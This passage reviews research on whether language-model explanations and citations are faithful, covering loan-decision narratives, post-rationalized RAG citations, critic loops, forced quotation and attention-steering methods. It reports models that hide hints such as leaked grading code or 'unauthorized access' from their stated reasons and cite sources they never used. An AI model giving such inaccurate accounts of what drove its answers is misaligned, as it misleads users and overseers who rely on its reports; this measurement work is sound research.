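The errors in these studies fall into five kinds. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, use similar categories. They created test cases by swapping features in correct explanations, reversing relationships, leaving features out, inserting false claims and cutting texts short. They also list unsupported causal claims among the errors that occur naturally. The loan applicant with the 48-month term could encounter all five kinds:

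| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Reversal | "Your 'critical' credit history counted against you." |
| Reordering | "Your low account balance was the main obstacle." |
| Addition | "The amount you asked for also raised your risk." |
| Omission | The text never mentions that the credit history helped. |
| Unsupported causal link | "Your balance was low because you spend too much, which makes you likely to default." |

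A false value, such as the invented lack of job offers, is both an omission and an addition, because it replaces the true value.

The measured error rate depends on how strictly errors are counted. Mermigkis and colleagues had three open models write explanations from the output of five attribution methods and checked the texts by hand. They found errors in 22 percent of the explanations by GPT-OSS 20B, 33 percent by DeepSeek-R1 14B and 41 percent by Qwen3 30B. These figures count faulty texts, while Van den Bulck and colleagues count individual features, so a model with 95 percent accuracy per feature could still produce many faulty texts. Mermigkis and colleagues also expected an explanation to cover every feature, so a text that discussed only the main reasons would fail even if a reader would prefer it.

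A reader can find reversals and reorderings by comparing a text with its table, but must also judge what the text should contain to decide whether an addition or omission is a fault. A summary of three features out of 17 must omit 14, but omitting the only one that helped the applicant makes the case look more one-sided than it was.

Unsupported causal links are the hardest to detect because they often accompany a correct report of the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that have appeared in published research. One is the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score. In the loan example, shortening the term by one month would then lower the estimated risk by 0.14. Another is the claim that a feature with a higher score matters more in the real world, so that the length of a loan affects repayment more than the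 borrower's balance does. Standard attribution methods support neither claim without strong assumptions about how the data were generated.

The narrative style encourages causal links. One measure that Cedro and Martens propose rewards 19 causal phrases, such as "due to" and "as a result", whether or not the evidence supports the connection.

In a small example from their own model narrative, a credit model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount", and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back. The sequence makes the scores easier to follow, but the scores contain no information about which feature the model used first, because SHAP averages over every possible order of the features.

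## Can an explanation match its evidence and still misdescribe the decision?

A reader can rely on an explanation of a decision only if the evidence contains what caused the decision and the text reports that evidence correctly. Comparing the text with the evidence checks only the second condition.

Suppose a bank sends out 100 loan explanations. The attribution step finds the real causes in 80 cases, and the text reports its evidence correctly in 90. The number of explanations that are correct in both respects depends on how the errors overlap. It is 80 if all 10 faulty texts are among the 20 cases with wrong evidence, and 70 if they are all among the cases with good evidence. If the errors are independent, the expected number is 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72.

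In all these situations, 90 of the 100 explanations would pass a check of the text, although 10 to 20 of those 90 rest on the wrong evidence. With a perfect writer model, all 100 would pass, but no more than 80 would be right until the selection improved too (leaving aside cases where two errors happen to cancel).

The true figure could well be near the lower end. GPT-4o-mini reversed the effect of work experience because the random forest had learned something surprising, but a surprising score can still be correct. If language models mostly misreport evidence that is surprising, many of their errors will involve correct evidence.

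### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues make the same distinction for documents. Their three conditions for a faithful citation are that the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. They refer to the claim rather than the cited statement because the statement can be as short as one word. In one answer, the model cites a document for the word "tallest", and the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A document about giraffes could contain "tallest" without supporting that claim.

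The finished answer alone doesn't show whether a cited document influenced it, so Wallat and colleagues derive two requirements that are easier to test. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations if the answer stays the same.

They also say that citations a system looks up after writing the answer are unfaithful by design. This claim is too broad if it includes methods such as *ContextCite*.

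### The Command R+ experiment

Wallat and colleagues tested the requirement about irrelevant documents on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They asked it 1,444 real user questions and gave it five Wikipedia passages for each. Command R+ first predicts which passages are relevant and then which it will cite. It then writes an answer without citations and writes the answer again with citations.

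The researchers took a phrase for which the model had cited a source, added it to the end of a different document, and ran the model again. For example, Command R+ answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The new answer cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

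Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper, give these counts:

| Document that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared in the answer | Model cited the altered document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
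| Cited before for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages are based only on the cases in which the phrase reappeared, because the other cases had no matching statement to compare. The 57 percent figure equals 39 percent of all 702 tests.

The paper's experiment counted how often the model cited a document that the researchers had altered. The abstract says more broadly that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, and other authors have repeated this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for instance, applies the figure to citations in current systems generally. The share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful could be higher or lower, since the experiment didn't measure it.

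### Does citing a planted phrase show post-rationalization?

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common and may work by matching words. The planted phrases are good evidence of word matching but weaker evidence that the answer came from memory. Command R+ could have learned from the two original passages that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed, then cited every passage containing his name when it wrote the version with citations. In that case, the answer would have come from the documents, and only the extra citation would be wrong.

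Alternatively, the planted phrase may have influenced the answer. In a check included in the published version, the researchers took the cases in which the model had cited an altered document and gave it only that document. The model produced the original statement in 14 to 21 percent of these cases. When given the documents it had originally cited instead, it did so in only 30 to 41 percent.

The researchers conclude that most of the altered documents did not contain the claim. That seems right, but the difference is smaller than they expected. The model may have already known some answers, or a name at the end of an irrelevant passage may have worked as a hint. A run with no documents would help distinguish these possibilities. The low rate for the original documents suggests either that many original citations were unfaithful or that the model's wording varies too much for this check to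 work well.

The requirement concerns irrelevant documents, but a passage that ranked in the search's top five and now contains the answer is not clearly irrelevant. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. They tested one model, compressed to run on a single graphics processor, on one set of questions.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They added four words from the model's answer to a relevant passage that the model had not cited. In one case, this moved the citation for Heath Ledger's role as the Joker from an article about Ledger to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The added words moved the citation in 14.0 percent of cases on the question set that Wallat and colleagues used, and in 14.8, 9.1 and 2.9 percent on three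 other datasets.

These rates are much lower than 57 percent, partly because the experiments were designed differently. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those in which the phrase did not reappear. They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the right passage to cite the wrong one, whereas Command R+ could cite both. The models also differ, so we can't tell from these experiments how much each factor matters.

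Khan and Bhuyan compare the altered passages with the same passages without the planted words, which the original did not do. When they inserted a passage from an unrelated question and planted nothing in it, the models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases. This suggests that the 12 percent for unrelated documents in the Command R+ experiment was mostly caused by the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan still warn that a model told to answer from the passages may cite one that now contains the words just because it is following that instruction.

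A test that reruns a model also needs to allow for random variation. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent answer everyday questions by searching the web, then regenerated its answers from the saved search results. The agent's decision about whether to cite a particular document changed 15 percent of the time, even with identical input. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this problem by always taking the model's most probable next word.

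Selvam and Ghosh also compared pairs of documents that supported the same fact. Rewriting one document with headings and lists instead of continuous prose increased its citations by an average of 0.50 per answer, while the other document's citations hardly changed. The evidence for the fact stayed the same, so the layout, or the small wording changes that came with it, affected how often the document was cited.

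The agent cited 85.1 percent of first-ranked documents and 42.8 percent of fifth-ranked ones, probably in large part because better documents tend to rank higher. The order itself had a smaller effect. Swapping two matched documents changed the citation rate by only 7.9 percentage points, and by zero in a follow-up.

### Citations for answers from memory

Changing the facts in the passages gives more direct evidence about memory than planting a phrase. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), the researchers replaced the value that a model had stated, such as a date, in every passage that contained it. If the model still gives the old value, it can't have read it there. These are the results for the four larger models:

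| Model | Claims from memory that had a citation | Claims from the passages that had a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 of 38 | 392 of 417 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 35 | 373 of 390 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50 of 56 | 209 of 224 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 of 70 | 362 of 371 |

Overall, the models cited a source for 94 percent of the claims they made from memory and 95 percent of the claims they drew from the passages. Readers could therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it had a citation.

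In this experiment a reader could catch the problem because the cited passage now gives a different value. In ordinary use the passage would usually agree with the model's memory, so a model that answered from memory and cited the passage would pass any test of whether the passage supports the answer. The counts don't measure how often that happens, because a model that switches to the new value when the passage changes might still have answered from memory when the passage and its memory agreed.

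One reason for the weak connection could be that the process that selects a model's citations is partly separate from the one that produces its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that control citations. The researchers ran the model on simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that stated the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and recorded whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

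One important signal was at the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying it from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both. Van Dort and Heuss interpret the signal as a marker that the name also occurs in the document. The signal at the answer itself was not among the most decisive, although they had expected the strongest effect there.

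Strengthening the relevant parts of the model could also restore over 90 percent of missing citations, and it hardly affected whether the answers were correct. This fits the idea that citing and answering are separate processes, but the researchers studied one small model with one document at a time and did not trace how it produced the answers.

On legal questions, too, models' citations can change while their accuracy stays about the same. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) added one sentence to the prompt, allowing models to reason without naming an article of law when they were unsure of its number. In three models, the share of answers that cited an article fell from 71–90 percent to about 5 percent, while accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points. A fourth model changed less. Naming the article evidently contributed little to accuracy. The models drew these citations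 from their training, though, so the result may not apply to citations of retrieved documents.

### Evidence that the model retrieves but does not use

Researchers can detect when a model answers from memory, without altering any documents, by asking about facts that changed after its training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 such facts, including athletes' new clubs, companies' new executives and revised drug labels. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenAI's web search. In 53.6 percent of cases, the model answered from the short excerpts in the search results without opening a page.

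In one case, the researchers asked whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's website. Chriss had left the job five months earlier, and the article was out of date.

Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-model setups the same ten search results for each fact. The share of cases without an opened page ranged from 2.6 to 76.0 percent. For Luna it was 9.9 percent, so how much a model reads also depends on the search tool. These are the error rates for all seven together:

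| What the model did | Outdated answers | Cited page contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The difference doesn't prove that reading more would have prevented the errors. Qwen3-8B, the weakest model on several measures, also opened pages least often, so it contributes heavily to the first row.

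Walters and colleagues call a citation "unfaithful" when the cited page contradicts the answer, a mismatch with the evidence that an entailment test could detect. What Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization is harder to detect because the cited page supports the answer. When a model answers from excerpts, its citation can also misrepresent what influenced the answer, even if the answer is right. The model cites a whole page but saw only a sentence or two of it, so the rest of the page can't have influenced the answer.

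Putting the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt removed many errors but not all. Of 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club, Gemma 4 31B wrongly agreed with 14 when it had to search and with none when it had the page. Qwen3-8B wrongly agreed with 16 of 49 claims when it searched and with 8 of 49 when it had the page.

To find out why, the researchers estimated which club three of the models favored at each layer. Every prompt included a list of facts that named the old club, and one version also included the current Wikipedia page. When Qwen3-8B failed, it typically favored the new club in some of the later layers but switched to the old club before the end, so the page had influenced the model without determining its answer.

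This makes "used" and "unused" too simple as labels. Removing the page in such a case could make the old club even more probable without changing the answer. The method shows which answer the model favored at each layer, but Walters and colleagues did not intervene to test what caused the change.

### Measuring citation and influence separately

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) describe a system that reports support and influence separately. It checks whether the answer is right, whether the citations match the documents that people marked as evidence, and whether removing each document changes the output. They tested it with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,405 questions that each require facts from more than one document. The model answered 53.5 percent of the questions correctly, and its citations scored 71.6 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall. The model therefore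 often cited the right documents without giving the right answer.

The test of influence removes one document at a time and generates the answer again:

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations)

Each change runs from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With ten documents per question, this takes about eleven runs, so Faizan and Alharthi turned it off for the main experiment. They report it for a single question, whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The answer was right and the citations matched the marked evidence perfectly, but the influence scores gave a different picture:

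| | Strong influence | Weak influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited documents | 1 | 1 |
| Documents not cited | 7 | 1 |

Faizan and Alharthi call this a gap between citation and influence, and suggest that passages about other American filmmakers helped lead the model to answer "American". The scores don't support such a specific conclusion. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, so at least half of the documents normally qualify. The average score here was 0.97 out of 1, which means even the documents with "weak" influence scored at least 0.65.

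Removing almost any document evidently changed almost all the words. The measure can't distinguish a new answer from a new wording, since replacing "Yes" with "Yes, both were American" counts as a 75 percent change in the words. The example shows how to report the two results side by side, but it is weak evidence of how often citations and influence diverge.

### When a different model writes the explanation

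All these experiments concern models that cite sources for their own answers. In the loan example, the language model explains a decision it did not make, and its text can depend entirely on evidence that played no part in that decision. The paragraph meets all three conditions for a faithful citation, because the bank's table is in the prompt, supports the paragraph and causes the language model to write it. If the bank scored the wrong risk model, the paragraph would still meet those conditions but give the wrong reasons for the refusal.

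A bank would therefore need to test two causal links, each by rerunning a different model:

| Question | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evidence affect the decision? | Shorten the loan in the application and rerun the risk model | The estimated risk doesn't change, although the table gives the loan's length a high score |
| Did the evidence affect the text? | Reverse the sign of the credit history in the table and rerun the language model | The text calls the credit history harmful both times |

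Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested the second link by giving language models tables with reversed signs. A good result on that test is not evidence about the risk model. The first link is harder to test when either of two problems would be enough for a refusal.

Van Dort and Heuss point out that checks made from outside a model test whether a source could support a claim, not whether it caused the claim. Looking inside the language model would not help either when it is explaining another model's decision. Its internal signals could show why it called the low balance a problem, but not why the risk model refused the loan.

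Using a separate writer does have one advantage. If the writer adds a reason that isn't in the evidence, that reason can only be a guess or general knowledge. When a model explains its own answer, such a reason could be real information about the decision or an invention, and a reader can't easily tell which.

### When support is enough

Someone who wants to know the capital of Germany may not care whether the model got "Berlin" from the cited document or from its training. If the document is reliable and states that Berlin is the capital, it is enough to confirm the answer. Worledge and colleagues therefore treat supporting sources as the right kind for verifying an output.

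A strict causal standard would rule out some useful citations. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that a regulatory decision may cite a paragraph only if removing that paragraph would change the decision. Under this rule, a model that can already name Germany's capital without a source could never validly cite one for it. If two paragraphs were each enough to justify a decision, the model could cite neither, because removing one would still leave the other to support the decision.

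Support is therefore enough for checking facts only if the source is sound and the reader can see any important evidence against the claim. The PayPal answer failed because the article it cited was genuine but out of date. Post-rationalization makes such failures more likely, because a model that selects sources that match its memory may leave out a newer document that contradicts it. A reader who checks only the cited source would then find support for a false answer.

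The cause of a system's answer matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the system or how to correct it. Wallat and colleagues argue that readers often can't judge a complex legal or medical answer, so they rely on the credibility of its sources. Relying on them makes sense only if the answer came from those sources. The researchers suggest that a model that answers from memory should leave out the citation or name its memory as the source, although the model would have to be able to detect when it is doing so.

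A supporting document does little to help a developer understand why a model made a false statement. Worledge and colleagues add that some tasks need both sources that support the output and sources that influenced it. For example, a lawyer who uses a model to draft a document needs supporting sources to check that the draft follows local law, and influential ones to see which earlier documents it borrowed from.

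A refused applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" is asking what caused the risk model's decision, and evidence that supports a stated reason can't answer that. A reliable study showing that long loans fail more often would support the claim that a 48-month loan is risky. But if the refusal depended on the applicant's short time in their current job, shortening the loan would not help them.

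## What makes the explanations more faithful, and what does it cost?

If an explanation reverses a score, a bank can catch the error by comparing the explanation with the table, then have the language model rewrite it. This doesn't help when an explanation leaves out what changed the model's answer, because the text may not contradict the evidence. Researchers have therefore developed separate remedies for the two problems and have made more progress on the first.

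### Checking and rewriting

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* turns the comparison between a narrative and its SHAP table into a critic loop:

1. A language model, the checker, extracts the narrative's claims, and a program compares them with the table, as in Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' test of rank, sign and value.
2. The writer model receives a list of the mismatches, in some versions with instructions for correcting them.
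3. The writer model rewrites the narrative, and the checker reads it again.

The loop stops when the checker finds no mismatch or has read the narrative three times. The researchers tried it on 100 narratives about exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes, each covering four features. An older DeepSeek model had written them, and the researchers chose the worst of its four batches. Each of five newer models did both the checking and the rewriting. At the start, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found errors in 30 narratives. The table shows how many were still faulty at the end, according to each model's own checks.

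| Model | List of mismatches only | With corrections | With corrections and advice on style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

In the best result, Claude's faulty narratives fell from 30 to 3, which is the 90 percent reduction that the paper reports after three rounds. This reduction took two rewrites, because the first round only checks the original text.

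Claude and GPT-5 did well without corrections, probably because their prompt also contained the SHAP table, so they could look up the right answer. The other three models needed to be told what to change. Corrections could also keep a model from fixing an error. One narrative listed its features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". The correction was to reorder the sentences and change nothing else, so Claude left the misleading phrase in place.

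Advice on style brought errors back, and Mistral's rank accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.770. In one credit narrative, a feature that counted against the borrower came between two that helped. The advice was to move it after all the favorable ones, which would read better but imply the wrong ranking.

Most models improved little after the second rewrite, even when the loop ran for ten rounds. Longer narratives were harder to repair. With eight features instead of four, Mistral's final rank accuracy fell from 0.980 to 0.808, though Claude's fell only from 0.960 to 0.939.

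### The checker also grades the result

The same checker guides the revisions and counts the remaining errors, so the 90 percent figure partly measures how well the writer could pass the checker. The researchers read the narratives that still failed and found that some were arguably correct. They did not look for faulty narratives that had passed, which they considered rare because the extraction model had missed none in Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' test with shuffled tables. But that test hardly covered narratives with a single error, which are likely to occur late in the revision loop.

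Repeated checking also makes a missed error more likely, because the loop stops as soon as a narrative passes. Suppose the checker misses a particular error 5 percent of the time and the writer never fixes it. If the misses are independent, the narrative will pass one of its three checks with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

Checkers also disagreed about the same text. Before any rewriting, the rank accuracy of the 100 narratives was 0.847 when measured with Llama's checker and 0.912 with DeepSeek's. When all five models extracted the claims and voted, the number of faulty narratives from Claude fell from 3 to 1, but DeepSeek's results mostly got worse, because its own extraction had been better than the vote. The same vote was still used both to guide the revisions and to grade them. A fairer test would have people, or a checker that had no part in the loop, grade a sample of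 the final narratives.

Some edits made to satisfy the checker probably help readers too. A football narrative originally called the effects of two features "slight" and "minor", which left it unclear which feature mattered more. Claude changed it to call them the second and third most important.

The loop has the same gaps as the original test. A narrative that gives an invented reason for an effect can still pass, and the writer can fix a wrong number by deleting it.

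### Forcing exact quotations

With documents, software can prevent one kind of error while the model is writing. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a system for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where a paraphrase of an approved procedure may not be acceptable. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. From then on, the software changes the model's score l(v) for each possible next word or word piece v:

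l′(v) = l(v) if v continues a passage in the source, or closes the bracket

l′(v) = −∞ otherwise

A score of −∞ means a probability of zero. If the source contains "a flood forced it to close in 2011" and the model has written "[a flood forced it to", the model can only write "close" or end the quotation, unless the same words appear elsewhere in the source followed by a different word. After the closing bracket, it can write freely again.

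Signé and colleagues compared this with simply telling the same models to put quotations in brackets. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, two of them medical. An answer counts as correct if the quoted words exactly match the reference answer.

| Model | Exact quotations: told / forced | Correct answer quoted: told / forced | Seconds per answer: told / forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% / 100.0% | 20.1% / 21.4% | 1.3 / 2.8 |
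| Mistral Nemo | 63.9% / 98.5% | 24.1% / 28.4% | 1.6 / 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.1% / 100.0% | 32.8% / 32.6% | 1.3 / 2.9 |

The few failures seem to occur when the model writes the bracket and the next letter as a single unit, so the software doesn't detect that a quotation has begun. The added time depends on the source. On one medical dataset with long documents, answers took more than 6 seconds instead of about 2. Fluency scores hardly changed.

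Without the constraint, a model can invent a quotation that looks convincing. One source described a personality test as "open to anyone irrespective of experience", but a model that had only been given instructions quoted this in brackets as "anyone in the general public".

The constraint improved the wording of quotations far more than it improved the answers. Few quotations exactly matched the reference answers, partly because one dataset's reference answers are complete sentences, which a short quotation can't match. But on multiple-choice medical questions, all of Qwen3's quotations were exact and only 51 percent matched the correct answer, since a model can also quote a wrong option exactly.

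A quotation can even reverse the meaning of its source. If a document states that the museum "did not reopen in 2013", the rule allows the model to quote "reopen in 2013", because those words appear there in that order. Signé and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees only that the quoted words are in the source, and that the choice of words depends on the model's reasoning.

### Guiding the explanation with relevance scores

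Neither a critic loop nor an exact quotation shows what caused a decision. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) try to include that information directly in the explanation. Their method, for a model that explains its own answer, has an attribution step and then supplies the evidence by changing the model's attention as it writes, instead of adding text to the prompt.

The model first answers a question. Relevance propagation then gives each word or word piece i of the question a score Rᵢ between 0 and 1. While the model writes its explanation, the method adds these scores to its attention:

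A′ᵢ = Aᵢ + αRᵢ

Aᵢ is the attention the model would normally give to word i, and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose α is 0.06, and "professor" and "the" each receive an attention of 0.02 but have relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.05. Their new attention values are 0.074 and 0.023, so "professor" now has about three times as much influence on the next word as "the". The method repeats this for every word of the explanation and requires no training.

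### A hint that changes the answer

To test the method, Alon and colleagues needed cases where they knew at least part of what had caused an answer. They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again in a new conversation with a hint pointing to a different, randomly chosen answer. If the model switched to the answer in the hint, they took the hint to be the cause and asked the model for its reasons. A faithful explanation should mention the hint.

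They used four kinds of hint. One cited a Stanford professor's opinion, and another told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. The other two hid the answer in metadata attached to the question or in grading code. For each kind, they collected 1,000 cases in which the hint changed the answer. Another language model judged whether the explanation used the hint, and three people who checked 96 of its judgments agreed with it about 93 percent of the time.

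The researchers asked for reasons in two ways. The general question was simply what the reasons for the choice were. The specific question asked for the "true reason" and told the model to list any hint from outside the question separately. These are the shares of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations that used the hint, without and with the added attention:

| Hint | General question | Specific question |
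|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 36.1% → 47.7% | 59.4% → 65.6% |
| Unauthorized access | 8.6% → 15.9% | 48.3% → 62.3% |
| Metadata | 3.0% → 10.0% | 7.2% → 13.4% |
| Grading code | 2.8% → 10.7% | 24.5% → 25.8% |

The method helped in every case, but most explanations still left out the hint. After the general question, 52 percent still omitted the professor's opinion, 84 percent the unauthorized access, 89 percent the grading code and 90 percent the metadata. Changing the question often helped more than changing the attention. For unauthorized access, asking the specific question without any change to the attention raised the share of explanations that mentioned the hint from 8.6 to 48.3 percent.

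The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar. With the general question, its mentions of metadata rose from 11.6 to 22.3 percent and its mentions of the professor from 66.3 to 69.1 percent.

In one successful example, Llama had to estimate 153 + 44, and a hint about unauthorized access led it to choose "700 to 899". In its ordinary explanation, Llama calculated the sum as 197 and then wrote that 197 lies between 700 and 899. With the added attention, it wrote that it had obtained the answer through the system.

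In another example, a team has $90 to spend on soccer balls that cost $15.60 each, enough for five. The grading code gave the answer as six. The new explanation still included a false calculation that came to six, then added that this agreed with the grading code. The researchers also used a keyword check, which counts this as mentioning the hint. But the explanation presents the hint as confirming the answer, when the hint caused it.

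The test also includes only cases in which the hint made a difference, so always naming the hint as an influence would earn a perfect score. The results therefore show fewer omissions but can't show whether false claims of influence increased. This matters especially for the specific question, because it suggests that there was a hint to report.

### Where and how strongly to intervene

Alon and colleagues changed the attention in layers 17 to 19. They chose these layers by tracking the score of the chosen answer through Llama's layers. The score stayed near zero until about layer 17 and then rose sharply, which they take as the point where the model begins to commit to an answer. In a test on 100 cases, these layers worked better than the other three-layer groups they tried.

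For α, they looked for the strongest setting that left the text readable. They measured this by the share of different words:

distinct-1 = number of different words / total number of words

Below 40 percent, the text tended to repeat itself. In one bad case, the explanation kept repeating that the professor's answer was incorrect. The number of such texts rose sharply at an α of 0.06 for Llama and above 0.1 for Qwen, so the researchers used those values.

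Distinct-1 detects repetition but not nonsense. One published explanation scores 40.5 percent, just above the limit, but is a jumble of statements about the energy of a hydrogen atom.

An adaptive version sets α separately for each explanation. It raises α by 0.01 if distinct-1 is above 45 percent, lowers it by 0.005 if distinct-1 is below 35 percent, and writes the explanation again, up to 15 times. With the general question, this raised the rate at which Llama mentioned the professor from 47.7 to 62.3 percent, unauthorized access from 15.9 to 32.0 percent, metadata from 10.0 to 15.2 percent, and the grading code from 10.7 to 34.0 percent. The paper gives the sample size as 100 cases per hint in one place and 1,000 in another.

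This improvement makes some explanations less readable. The target range of 35 to 45 percent extends below the researchers' own limit of 40, so the adaptive version accepts some texts that they would otherwise consider too repetitive. It also needs about seven attempts per explanation on average.

### What the ablations show

The researchers also replaced or removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Taking the scores from the model's attention instead of from relevance propagation produced smaller gains. On 100 cases with the professor's hint, the share of explanations that used the hint was 34 percent with no intervention, 45 percent with attention scores and 49 percent with relevance propagation. For the grading code, the figures were 3, 4 and 10 percent.

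Changing the attention for only the first word or first sentence of the explanation had little effect. Mentions of metadata stayed at about 3 percent, compared with 10 percent when the change applied to the whole explanation.

By default, relevance propagation starts from the first word or word piece of the answer, which in the published examples is "Answer". That word would be the same whichever option the model chose. Starting from the chosen letter should explain the choice better, but it worked about equally well. The method may therefore help partly by drawing attention to conspicuous parts of the prompt, whether or not they affected the choice. Testing it on hints that had no effect would help settle this.

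The gains carried over to other question sets. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, Llama's mentions of metadata rose from 3.0 to 35.0 percent with the general question. Some results got worse with the specific question. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, mentions of the professor fell from 77.7 to 67.7 percent. Alon and colleagues suggest this happened because they had chosen α for the general question.

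Llama's explanations were also more likely to mention a hint that had changed the answer when it came from a Stanford professor (21.2 percent of the time) than when it came from a taxi driver (2.3 percent). The added attention raised these figures to 43.8 and 13.0 percent. The ratio between them fell from about nine to about three, but the gap grew from 19 to 31 percentage points, so whether the bias shrank, as Alon and colleagues say, depends on the measure.

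### Training a model to report what it relied on

Zhou and colleagues take a different approach, and their test includes information that had no effect. They define two errors:

- An *omission* occurs when information influenced the answer but the model doesn't report relying on it.
- A *false attribution* occurs when the model reports relying on information that did not influence its answer.

The two rates combine into the score on which the frontier models did little better than guessing:

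balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model that always or never credits the information scores 0.50, so blaming every hint brings no advantage.

To train a model with their CREDIT method, the researchers first have it answer questions that come with added information (a suggested answer, a passage, a search result or another AI's answer). The model ends each response with a line naming what it relied on. The researchers then apply their usual test, rerunning each question four times without the information to find out whether it mattered. They correct the final line to match, leave the rest of the response unchanged, and train the model on the result.

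These are the results for users' suggestions on 105 new questions:

| Model | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

On a larger set of 1,708 questions, the trained models scored between 0.79 and 0.81. All of them did better than the eleven frontier models, none of which had this training.

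However, a simple rule also does well on this test. The rule is to assume that the suggestion influenced the answer whenever the two match. It scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. On the harder cases, where the answer and the suggestion match, the rule can do no better than chance. The three main trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on these cases, so they had learned something beyond matching. These scores are probably the fairer measure of the method.

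The effect of training also depends on which part of the response it corrects. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74 but the final answer stayed at 0.50, so a user who saw only the answer would not have benefited.

The benefits of training on several kinds of information carried over partly to new kinds. For Qwen3-8B, the score for metadata rose from 0.51 to 0.75, and the score for users' claims to be experts rose from 0.68 to 0.79. The score for notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) hardly improved, from 0.62 to 0.63. Training only on users' suggestions lowered the scores for other kinds of information. The score for search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because the model had learned to credit either a suggestion or nothing.

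In most of the remaining false attributions, the model credited information that agreed with the answer it would have given anyway. In most of the omissions that the researchers examined, the model presented an answer it had taken from the information it was given as its own knowledge. The training makes the model report influence more often but doesn't reduce that influence, so a model that follows a wrong suggestion will usually still follow it after training and then report that it did.

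If the user can rerun the model without the suggestion, one extra run is more accurate than the training. Its balanced accuracy against the researchers' labels is about 0.97, though this is slightly too high because the run was one of the four behind each label. Training is more useful when the user can't rerun the model, or when there are many pieces of information to test, because the full procedure already takes eight extra runs per answer with two pieces.

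### Contradicting the explanation

An explanation can also be tested by contradicting what it says. In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reason that this should shift the prediction if the explanation names what the prediction depends on. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and gives the four-year term as its reason. A contrary hint might state that the term is no obstacle. If the recommendation stays the same, the term was probably not the reason, or not the only one.

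FaithLM scores an explanation by the size of the shift, then repeatedly revises the explanation and the prompt that produced it to raise that score. Chuang and colleagues report consistent gains over self-explanations on three datasets with several models.

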